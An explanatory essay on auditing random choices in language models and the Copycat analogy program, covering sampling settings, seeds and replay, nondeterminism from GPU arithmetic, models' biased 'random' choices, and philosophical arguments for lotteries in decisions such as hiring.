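# Auditing random choices inside a reasoning system

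## How a reasoning system makes a random choice, and what an audit asks

Many reasoning systems make some of their choices at random. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. Some older programs for finding analogies also used weighted random choice to decide which idea to pursue next. Auditing such a system means checking whether its decisions are acceptable. Randomness makes this harder because two runs on the same case can give different results even when neither contains an error.

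Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The system can answer "interview", "hold" or "reject", and for one applicant the probabilities of those answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These probabilities are the *sampling distribution*. The employer runs the system once and gets "reject", which is the *realised draw*. The applicant had an even chance of an interview and wants to know what happened. An auditor can examine the distribution or the draw, and the two support quite different conclusions.

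### From scores to probabilities

Suppose first that the system answers at once, in a single word. A language model deals in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens at one step. The model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ,

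pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more uniform when raised and more concentrated on the likeliest option when lowered.

Suppose the three answers have scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, and the rest of the vocabulary is ignored. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 5, 3 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the applicant's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Halving the temperature squares the exponentials, giving 25, 9 and 4 out of 38. Doubling the temperature from 1 instead takes the square roots of 5, 3 and 2.

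| Temperature | interview | hold | reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

(The top row adds to 1.01 because of rounding.) "Interview" is the most likely choice at every temperature. But for the same application and the same scores, the risk of rejection is two and a half times as high at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, so whoever set the temperature affected the applicant's chances. As T falls towards zero, "interview" becomes almost certain. The formula is undefined at T = 0, and software that accepts that setting usually takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

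Developers often trim the distribution as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them in the same way. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that the number of tokens kept under top-p therefore varies with the shape of the distribution. For the applicant at T = 1, a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.75 both remove "reject" and raise the probabilities of the other two answers to 0.625 and 0.375.

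The order of these operations can change an applicant's chances. Hydari and Iqbal apply the temperature first and trim afterwards. At T = 2, "interview" and "hold" total only 0.74, so a top-p of 0.75 keeps "reject" as an option, with a probability of 0.26. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a provider ran a model correctly, gives a sampling algorithm that lists the trimming first. Read literally, that order leaves the applicant no chance of rejection. Two companies could therefore both document "temperature 2, top-p 0.75" and give the same applicant different chances of rejection.

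### From a random number to one option

To pick an option using probabilities, the computer also needs a random number. It normally gets one from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random for practical purposes. The generator starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same series of numbers.

The simplest way to use such a number is to lay the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1. "Interview" covers 0 to 0.5, "hold" covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "reject" covers the rest. A draw of 0.4 selects "interview", 0.6 selects "hold", and 0.85 would have produced the rejection.

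An auditor needs to know exactly how this procedure, the *selection rule*, works. If the options are listed in the opposite order, 0.4 gives "hold" and 0.6 gives "interview", even though the probabilities are the same. Karvonen and colleagues note that most modern systems for running language models use another rule. It adds a separate random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which yields the same distribution.

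Once the seed and everything else are fixed, only one result is possible. Hydari and Iqbal show why this holds for a whole text. Two identical copies of a model, given the same input and the same random numbers, pick the same first token. They then have the same text at the next step, so they pick the same token again, and so on to the end. This makes *replay* possible, which means running a case again with the same inputs and random numbers to get the same outcome. In a live service, tiny differences in how the hardware rounds its arithmetic can change the outcome, and customers may have little control over the seed. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists the seed setting as deprecated and includes the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed".

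### Many draws, one decision

Most current systems first write a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a language model produces before its answer, and every token of it is a separate random draw. The model adds each chosen token to the text, then scores the whole vocabulary again based on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token passages. They also caution against picturing the network as wandering at random among lines of thought, because under controlled conditions the scores are computed deterministically and chance enters when the software picks a token.

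A small example shows how such draws produce the applicant's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the reasoning can open in two ways. With probability 0.6 it begins with the applicant's experience, and the chances of "interview", "hold" and "reject" are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With probability 0.4 it begins with a gap in their employment, and the chances are then 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35. The overall chance of "interview" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for "hold" and 0.2 for "reject".

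An applicant's probability of rejection depends on when the auditor measures it. Before the run begins, it is 20 per cent. If the run opens with the employment gap, the model's scores just before the final word give a 35 per cent chance. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that scores read after a model has finished thinking describe a distribution conditional on the reasoning already written. In a real system, nobody can calculate the starting probability by summing over all possible chains of thought. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, describes a response as a sequence of correlated draws and says that a brand's chances of appearing in it form a compound that fits no standard statistical family.

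Temperature, too, acts on tokens and affects the decision only through them. Setting T = 0.5 at both steps of the example gives final chances of 0.66, 0.22 and 0.12, which are close but not equal to the figures for the one-word system. Random tokens may not produce a random decision. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, gave several models the results of ten coin tosses and asked them to predict the number of heads in a hundred. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini behaved almost deterministically and scaled up the proportion it had been given, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions looked like real draws from a distribution. The inference is indirect, since it rests on where long series of such predictions ended up from different starting points, and the models date from 2024. The result is still a reason to measure how random a decision is before arguing about it.

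Measuring a system's random choices often means running it and counting the results, because companies that buy access to a model may have no other way to measure them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, developers using that earlier model must either set temperature to 1.0 or leave it out. An employer who builds a screening system on one of these models therefore uses sampling settings that someone else chose.

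### Four questions for an auditor

The rejected applicant might put any of these to an auditor, and people often run them together:

1. Was the procedure followed?
2. Were the probabilities acceptable?
3. Why did this outcome occur?
4. Was this outcome acceptable?

A *distribution audit* checks the probabilities with which a system decides, usually by running the same case many times. It mainly helps to judge whether those probabilities were acceptable. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) argue in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that repeated runs are necessary, because a single response is one realisation of a random variable and cannot characterise the model. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task N times with no memory carried over, and estimate the probability of each answer as its count divided by N.

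One of their test cases resembles the applicant's. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments, which is a medium risk under the rules stated in the prompt. They put the case to one of Google's smaller Gemini models in five wordings, with 100 runs for each distribution, and found that the chance of a wrong "high risk" depended strongly on the wording. Under one wording, some replies opened with "High risk" and corrected themselves a few lines later. An auditor who counts the first label would score those replies as errors, even though every reply is right when read to the end. A distribution audit therefore needs a rule for what counts as the decision, and the auditor should set it before counting.

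Running an application twice, changing only the applicant's name or sex, is an unreliable test of whether that change affects the answer, because the answer can also differ by chance. If the possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two runs of the same application disagree 62 per cent of the time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore rejects comparisons between two single outputs and requires the entire distribution of outputs for each version.

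A *draw audit* checks that the declared procedure produced one particular outcome from the declared random numbers, which is evidence of whether the employer followed the procedure in this applicant's case. The auditor takes the logged number, say 0.85, applies the selection rule and confirms that the result is "reject". A distribution audit gives only indirect evidence about a single case. If a thousand runs give 400 rejections where the employer declared a probability of 0.2, the system does not match the declaration, but the count does not show what happened on the day of the decision. A draw audit takes the probabilities as given, so a system that rejected this applicant with probability 0.9 could still pass.

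It is harder to explain why the outcome occurred. A draw audit can show that the random number was 0.85 and that "reject" begins at 0.8, but few applicants would accept that as an explanation. A chain of thought involves hundreds of such numbers, with no obvious way to tell which ones mattered.

Neither audit determines whether the outcome was acceptable. The probabilities concern fairness *ex ante*, which is judged by the chances before the draw. The rejection must also be justified *ex post*, judged by the result after the draw, and someone has to read the application to assess that. A flawless draw does not make it a good decision to reject an applicant who plainly met every requirement, but the rejection may be defensible if all three possible answers were.

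### Why one outcome seems to prove nothing

The employer can easily reply that the system was designed to reject such applicants one time in five, and this was one of those times. The same reply works for any outcome with a positive probability, which in a language model means almost any outcome. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never removes the tail of the distribution, so every token, however absurd, keeps some chance of selection. Only a cut-off such as top-k or top-p excludes tokens entirely, and if the system then selects even one excluded token, that is enough to show a fault.

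The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being selected, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. Any one of those characters could in principle have been a very unlikely random draw.

A single outcome provides only a little evidence. Suppose a critic suspects that the system really rejects such applicants 60 per cent of the time. One rejection is three times as likely if the critic is right as if the employer is, which is some evidence but not enough to settle the question. If an auditor runs the case five more times with fresh random numbers, a procedure called *resampling*, and all five results are rejections, the new runs alone favour the critic by 243 to 1. A distribution audit relies on accumulating evidence in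 this way.

A draw audit resolves the puzzle differently, by checking the answer against the random number. The employer's reply depends on nobody knowing that number. If the logged number is 0.4 and "interview" runs from 0 to 0.5, then "reject" is an error or somebody changed the answer, and the employer can no longer call it an unlucky result that the design allows. When Karvonen and colleagues re-ran models with the provider's seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, whereas a test of the distribution alone would have passed many different texts.

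A replay that reproduces the original decision doesn't show how the seed was chosen. An employer could try seeds until one produced "reject" and still pass every replay. In "Accountable Algorithms", Joshua Kroll and colleagues therefore argue that the source of the randomness should be open to checking too.

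## Where randomness enters, and why a repeated run can differ

An auditor can replay a decision only by reproducing everything that varied between runs. A seed covers the random numbers a program generates, but not differences that arise in the computer's arithmetic. It also doesn't guarantee even odds when someone tells a language model to choose at random. Each of these cases needs its own kind of record. Randomness is easiest to observe where designers built it into the reasoning itself.

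### Chance built into the reasoning

Copycat is a computer program that solves small analogy puzzles. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) dates the start of the work to 1983 and presents the program as a model of how people let one concept slip into a related one when a situation calls for it. A harder puzzle replaces ijk with xyz. The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails because Copycat does not treat the alphabet as a circle, so z has no successor.

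A run begins with only the letters, which the program works on using small pieces of code called codelets. One codelet might check whether two neighbouring letters follow each other in the alphabet. Another might group repeated letters, link a letter in abc to a letter in xyz, or break an existing link. The codelets wait in a pool, each with an urgency score, and the program repeatedly picks one at random to run next. If three waiting codelets had urgencies of 5, 3 and 2, the program would normally pick them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random gives the less urgent codelets a chance to run, which they wouldn't get if the program always ran the most urgent one.

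Each codelet can change which codelets are likely to run later. When one finds that b comes after a, the program activates the concept "successor" in a network of about 60 concepts, and the active concept adds new codelets to the pool to look for successors elsewhere. A chance discovery early in a run can therefore influence much of what comes later.

Copycat also has a temperature, but the program calculates it from the state of the work, whereas a developer sets a language model's temperature from outside. Copycat's temperature starts at 100, falls as codelets build links and groups that fit together, and rises when those structures break up. Choices are close to even at high temperatures, and the program increasingly favours the stronger option as the temperature falls. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's example, a codelet chooses between two objects, one twice as salient as the other. It picks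 the more salient object twice as often at a middling temperature, barely more often at a very high one, and much more than twice as often at a very low one. An auditor therefore can't read the odds of a particular choice from a settings file, because they depend on everything that has happened in the run so far.

Mitchell and Hofstadter's *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* follows one run on the xyz puzzle. The program first linked a with x, b with y and c with z. Everything fitted, and the temperature fell almost to zero. Then the program tried to replace z by its successor and failed. The failure sent the temperature back to 100, which made existing structures easier to break. It also activated the concept of the alphabet's last letter, which in turn activated the concept of the first letter, and a codelet linked a with z. The program then read xyz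 from right to left, and the rule became "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". It answered wyz, which many people find the most insightful solution. On most runs, though, the program never linked a with z or soon broke the link, and it rarely answered wyz. The answers xyd, yyz and an unchanged xyz were all more common.

On a similar puzzle, Copycat rated a rare answer better than its most common one. If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? Most people say mrrkkk, replacing each j with the next letter. A subtler answer is mrrjjjj, which changes the group lengths from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 4. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, ran Copycat 1,000 times on this puzzle with a different seed each time. It answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. The temperature at the end of a run also serves as the program's rating of its answer, and a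 low temperature means that the structures behind the answer are strong and fit together. The final temperature averaged 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj.

An auditor who ran the program many times and took the majority answer would therefore get mrrkkk. An answer's frequency shows how easily Copycat reaches it, not how good it is. In an earlier set of about 650 runs, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, found no correlation between how often an answer came up and its final temperature, which is the program's own rating (lower is better). That rating has limits too, because a low temperature is evidence of a coherent interpretation, and an odd interpretation can be coherent. The answer nrrjjj, which they call bizarre, averaged 40, slightly better than the 42 for mrrkkk.

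Every run of Copycat begins from the same state, so the program, the puzzle and the seed should be enough to reproduce a run on a computer that runs one codelet at a time. Hofstadter and Mitchell point out that if every codelet had its own processor, working at its own speed, the designers could do without a random number generator, because accidents of timing would determine which codelet acted first. The program would be just as random, but there would be no seed from which to replay a run.

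Even a perfect replay gives the auditor hundreds of small events without explaining them. In the run that Mitchell describes step by step, a weak rule beat a stronger one by chance after 225 codelets. If the program had stopped there, it would have answered mrrddd. It recovered and eventually answered mrrjjjj with a temperature of 11. Hofstadter and Mitchell warn that describing such a run as a purposeful series of steps is the observer's own interpretation.

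Marshall's *Metacat* (1999) extends Copycat so that the program monitors its own processing. Unlike Copycat, Metacat can detect that it is repeating itself and can explain its answers. This gives an auditor a record of the ideas the program tried, in terms a person can follow, which a seed does not provide. After using the seed to confirm that the events happened, an auditor can use this record to begin to make sense of them.

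### Sampled tokens and what providers promise

Language models are designed to use randomness only when choosing each token, and a seed can in principle fix all of those choices. But the seed is useful only if the rest of the set-up is recorded too. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets outsiders check a model's output by running the model again. The customer signs a request that specifies the exact software package, the type of processor, the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and the seed. If the prompt draws on outside documents, the request can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of their exact contents.

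An employer who buys access from a large provider controls much less. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI in 2024 let developers set a seed and read a "system fingerprint" that helped them notice changes on OpenAI's side, and it promised "mostly consistent" results. As of late 2026, OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to leave out the temperature on their newest reasoning models. A developer who follows this advice cannot turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, and has no promise from OpenAI that a seed will reproduce an answer.

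The employer can still save the text. Every token is the result of a random draw, so a complete transcript records the outcomes even when nobody can recover the random numbers. The transcript alone can't replay the run or show that the provider drew the tokens with the right probabilities. But an employer who discards it, expecting to regenerate it if an applicant complains, may be unable to get the same text again.

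### How rounding changes an answer

Even if a provider honoured the seed or let the employer turn sampling off, two runs could still differ. The order of rounding in computer arithmetic can change the result without any intended random draw, which is called *numerical nondeterminism*.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model adds a great many numbers to produce each score.

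The order varies because providers share hardware among customers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that a server handles many requests together in a batch, whose size changes as requests arrive and finish. The server runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. To keep a GPU busy, the software may split a long sum into parts, compute them in parallel and combine the results. Whether it splits the sum, and into how many parts, depends on the batch size. The last digits of an applicant's scores can therefore depend on how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

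Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), identified varying server load as the main cause of differences between repeated runs. It rejected the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The company added that the problem also affects models running on other kinds of processor. Each calculation is repeatable if the batch of requests is the same. Joshi and colleagues observe that a server could be fully deterministic given everything in its batch and still look random to each customer, who sees only their own request.

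Such small errors usually change nothing. If "interview" has a probability of 0.5 and "hold" has 0.3, no plausible rounding error will make "hold" the top choice. Joshi and colleagues imagine a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny error can swap the two, even though the system always takes the most likely token. Sampling with a fixed seed is also vulnerable at the boundaries between options. If the range for "interview" ends at 0.5 and the random number is just below that, a slight shift in the boundary can change the result to "hold".

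Rounding has many chances to change a token in a chain of thought. If it changed one token in a thousand, a 500-token passage would have about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one change. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. Gond and colleagues saw this when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once a pair differed, the next matching stretch was usually close to zero tokens long.

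Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect by running one prompt 1,000 times without sampling, and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). These may represent fewer than 80 different decisions, since two outputs can reach the same conclusion in different words. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which final answers were often much steadier than the wording around them. They also cite tests in which a model's accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero. An auditor therefore can't assume that outputs differ only in wording, and it makes sense to count the different decisions as well as the different outputs.

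### Making the arithmetic repeatable

A provider could in principle record this source of variation too. Gond and colleagues note that most operations in a language model give the same result for a given request whenever the total batch size is the same, regardless of what the other requests contain. A log of batch sizes might therefore provide much of what a replay needs without exposing other customers' data. Engineers have instead concentrated on removing the dependence on load.

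Thinking Machines Lab used *batch-invariant kernels* to make repeated runs match. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph reports that all the repeated runs matched with these kernels. The kernels are slower because they give up the flexible splitting of work that makes GPUs fast. In Gond and colleagues' tests, standard software multiplied matrices at up to 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant version at up to 194 trillion. They also found that a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens a second in ordinary mode, but about 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

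LLM-42, proposed by Gond and colleagues, limits the extra computation for repeatable output mainly to the requests that need it. The server first generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates a recent stretch of them in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. It releases the tokens to the user if the two versions agree, and otherwise returns to the last matching token and continues from there. In their tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction. The method relies on kernels that treat every position in a batch alike, as most common kernels do.

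LLM-42 can make an answer repeatable only if someone asks for this before the model gives it. An employer who used the fast mode for a rejection cannot make that run repeatable after a complaint. Low-overhead determinism on request is therefore most useful to an organisation that decides in advance which decisions people may want to challenge.

EigenAI goes further and fixes the whole environment. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two separate machines, both with Nvidia H100 GPUs. In 10,000 runs they found no difference in the tokens or in the scores behind them. Their kernels reached 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones, so repeatability doesn't have to cause the heavy slowdowns that Gond and colleagues measured. However, EigenAI's kernels suit a particular family of GPUs, and somebody has to write and maintain them.

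The guarantee also holds only within one type of chip. When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the runs matched. Their test compared scores as well as text, and a difference in scores of about one part in ten million counted as a mismatch, so many of the texts may have been identical. But a check that requires identical scores would fail an honest provider if the auditor used a different type of GPU. If an applicant complains years later, the auditor may need the old hardware and drivers as well as the model. Faulty memory also caused differences during EigenAI's testing until the engineers turned on error correction.

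### When a prompt asks for a random choice

An employer might tell a model to choose at random between two equally good applicants. The prompt contains no random number and no rule for using one, so the model can only write a name. The chance of each name depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues tested a case where uneven odds are clearly harmful. They told a model that it was a security agent guarding four servers, A to D. It could inspect one server per request and was to choose each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows the inspection rates will target the server inspected least often, and will succeed unless the agent is inspecting it. If the lowest inspection rate is m, the attacker's success rate is 1 − m. Even inspection gives m = 0.25 and a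 success rate of 75 per cent, the lowest the agent can achieve.

Three Gemini models from Google each received 1,024 separate calls. Based on the servers the models picked, an attacker's calculated success rate was 96.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against the other two. One of those, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inspected server C in 70 per cent of calls and B in nearly all the rest. The models failed to carry out the right strategy even though the prompt had already spelled out that the choice should be even.

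The bias appears to come partly from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked different versions of the same models for a random digit and examined the probabilities directly. A version of OLMo 3 trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent. The base version, without that further training, gave each digit between about 6 and 14 per cent, where an even split would give each 10 per cent. The order of the options can matter too. Asked to choose among "left, right, up, down, fire", a model favoured "up", but when the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". If a model were choosing between two equally good job applicants, the order of their names could decide who gets the job.

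Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried values as high as 10, but the results still failed statistical tests for the intended distribution, and many replies became unreadable. Fixing the seed wouldn't help either, because a replay would reproduce the same biased choice.

Giving the model a random number did work. In one example, the prompt supplied the number 0.639 and asked for an even choice among seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth colour on the list. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test when they used such numbers to choose a digit, but the two smaller models failed. This method also helps the auditor, because the model only has to apply a stated rule to a recorded number, and anyone can check the result by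 hand.

Random draws can be unreliable even when the model runs code to make them. Gemini models wrote sensible programs that called a random number generator but set no seed, and the environment seems to have started from the same state each time, so supposedly independent draws came out the same. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed fixed this for models that followed the instruction, though calls made at nearly the same moment could still favour certain numbers. When the researchers asked models to make up their own seeds, the models showed their old bias in the seeds they chose. An employer who wants a fair draw should make it outside the model and log the number.

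### Does determinism make a system auditable?

Some engineers treat variation between runs as a defect and expect a system to become auditable once they remove it. This view has considerable merit. When numerical noise makes runs differ, a provider can blame any mismatch on rounding. Alves and colleagues point out that when every honest re-run gives identical output, two parties who distrust each other can settle a dispute by comparing files, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false result. Gond and colleagues add that repeatable runs help developers isolate bugs that appear only at certain batch sizes.

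Joshi and colleagues think this gets the priorities wrong. In their view, a language model defines a distribution over answers, and a deterministic system that gives one answer per prompt hides the rest of it. In their experiments, single deterministic runs underestimated the risk of rare but dangerous outputs, and models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the wording changed. This should worry an auditor. If the screening system always takes the most likely answer, it returns "interview" when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and also when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so an auditor who sees only the answer can't tell a close call from a clear judgement.

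This is a strong objection to always taking the likeliest answer, but a much weaker one to repeatability. A system can use a fresh seed for each run and record it, so that an auditor can replay any single run and also count the results of many. EigenAI allows this, since a customer can change the seed to get varied answers and anyone can still check each answer against its seed. Repeatable arithmetic also helps a distribution audit, because the differences between runs of the same request then come only from the seeds. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism, in which every run gives exactly the same output, extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits. They want the default to be "distributional reproducibility", where individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same.

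Neither kind of reproducibility gives a reason for the result of a draw. Gond and colleagues mention that many developers set their seeds to 42, an old joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. With that seed, the first number from Python's standard generator is 0.639, which falls in the part of the line assigned to "hold" in the one-word screening system. An employer who started every run with seed 42 would put every applicant with those probabilities on hold, although fresh seeds would have given about half of them an interview. Anyone could replay those decisions and get the same results, but the explanation for each would still be a number unrelated to the applicant.

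## When leaving a choice to chance can be justified

A random number isn't a reason why one applicant got "hold" and another got an interview, but an employer may still have a good reason to choose at random. One argument against doing so is that it can't produce a higher expected value than always picking the best option. Suppose the employer estimates that interviewing an applicant is worth 10 points to the company, holding the application 6 and rejecting it 1. A system that picks these options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 7, while simply interviewing the applicant is worth 10. Changing the probabilities can't raise the expected value above 10, because it is a weighted average of the options' values, and an average can't exceed the highest of them.

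In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) traces decision theorists' long-standing suspicion of coin-tossing to this argument. The argument assumes that the employer can put a value on every option, that an option is worth the same whether a person or a coin selects it, and that the employer can carry out whatever plan is best. Any of these assumptions can fail. Even if they all hold, it follows only that choosing at random can't be better than choosing the best option, which doesn't rule out tossing a coin between equally good options.

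### Ties and options that are hard to compare

A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans takes one without a reason to prefer it. Edna Ullmann‐Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), call this picking, and keep "choosing" for decisions that people make on the basis of reasons. If an employer has two applicants who are each worth 8 points, a coin toss between them is also worth 8, even if the coin favours one applicant nine times in ten. The toss is no better or worse than taking the first name on the list. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that using a coin doesn't remove the tie, because the employer now has endless equally good coins to pick from. The employer has to defend the judgement that both applicants are good enough and neither is better. If that judgement is right, there is no objection based on expected value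 to the draw, its odds or its result.

Two options can be hard to rank without being equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes cases in which slightly improving one option still doesn't make it better than the other. If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better option. An employer might have this difficulty ranking an inventive applicant and a reliable one.

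Zollman gives the example of a traveller choosing between an early flight, which protects his career, and a later one, which gives him a morning with his family. If only his career matters, the early flight is worth 1 and the later one 0. If only his family matters, the values are reversed. Suppose he thinks any weighting of the two is reasonable. Each flight then has a worst-case value of 0, while tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 under every weighting. If he judges options by their worst case, he will prefer the coin toss to either flight. But once the coin lands, he is left with one flight, whose worst-case value is still 0, so the reasoning that supports tossing the coin doesn't support taking the flight he ends up with.

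### Keeping an opponent guessing

When a footballer takes a penalty, the value of kicking left depends on what the goalkeeper expects. If the kicker goes left 70 per cent of the time, a goalkeeper who knows this can guess correctly 70 per cent of the time. Even odds reduce that to 50 per cent, the lowest the kicker can guarantee. The security agent that had to inspect four servers at random needed even odds for the same reason. The averaging argument fails here because it depends on each option having a fixed value, and these values change as the opponent responds to the probabilities.

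The opponent's uncertainty is what matters, so the kicker doesn't strictly need a coin. Zollman illustrates this with a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1, and the higher card wins. One player's card is face up and shows 0.6. The other holds a hidden card, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and may bet another $2. That player should always bet with a winning card and should bluff with a third of the losing ones. The player could roll a die to decide when to bluff, or could bluff on every card below 0.2 and on no other losing card, which requires no extra randomness. The opponent sees the same pattern of bets either way.

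An auditor of such a system therefore needs to check secrecy as well as the probabilities. If an attacker can learn the seed in advance, the defence fails, even if each server has exactly a 25 per cent chance of inspection. When the system selects server C tonight, the justification covers the unpredictable policy and its probabilities, but nothing about C itself made it the right server to inspect.

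### Sharing out something that can't be divided

Two patients may need the same kidney equally badly. The philosopher John Broome holds that each has a *claim* to it, meaning that each is owed it as a matter of fairness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, explain that on Broome's view the losing patient's claim doesn't disappear when the other patient gets the kidney. An even lottery gives the loser a real chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

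Broome extends the idea to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. Two claims with strengths of 3 and 2 would therefore get chances of 60 and 40 per cent. Jain and colleagues apply this to hiring, and also worry about many employers using the same software. If ten employers rank applicants identically and apply the same cut-off, all ten reject an applicant just below it. If each employer independently gives that applicant a 20 per cent chance, the risk of ten rejections falls to about 11 per cent.

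Weighted lotteries are much more controversial than lotteries with equal chances. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, names several philosophers who accept lotteries only when claims are exactly equal. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that a fair outcome comes first, and that any fairness a lottery adds can count only after that. This seems to favour giving the good to the person with the stronger claim. Others object that nobody can calculate the right weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods faces the same difficulty, and that uncertainty about who deserves what is a reason not to reject the same people every time. This reply is persuasive for near-ties but weaker when one applicant is plainly better qualified, because whoever runs the lottery then knowingly gives the weaker applicant a chance of displacing the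 stronger one.

When a random choice is justified as fair, the odds matter, whereas they don't when the options are simply tied. A 90:10 draw between two equally needy patients is unfair even though either would be an acceptable recipient. The fairness justification also depends on scarcity. If an employer can interview everyone who qualifies, a 20 per cent chance of rejection doesn't share anything out, and a qualified applicant who loses misses an interview that the employer could have given.

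### Exploration and forgetfulness

Sometimes a worse option is worth trying because the result can improve later choices. Suppose a diner's usual dish is worth 7. A new dish has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 3, for an average of 5.1. On a last visit, the diner should order the usual. With ten visits ahead, it is better to try the new dish first and then stick with whichever is better. That plan is worth a total of 76.2 on average, compared with 70 for ordering the usual every time.

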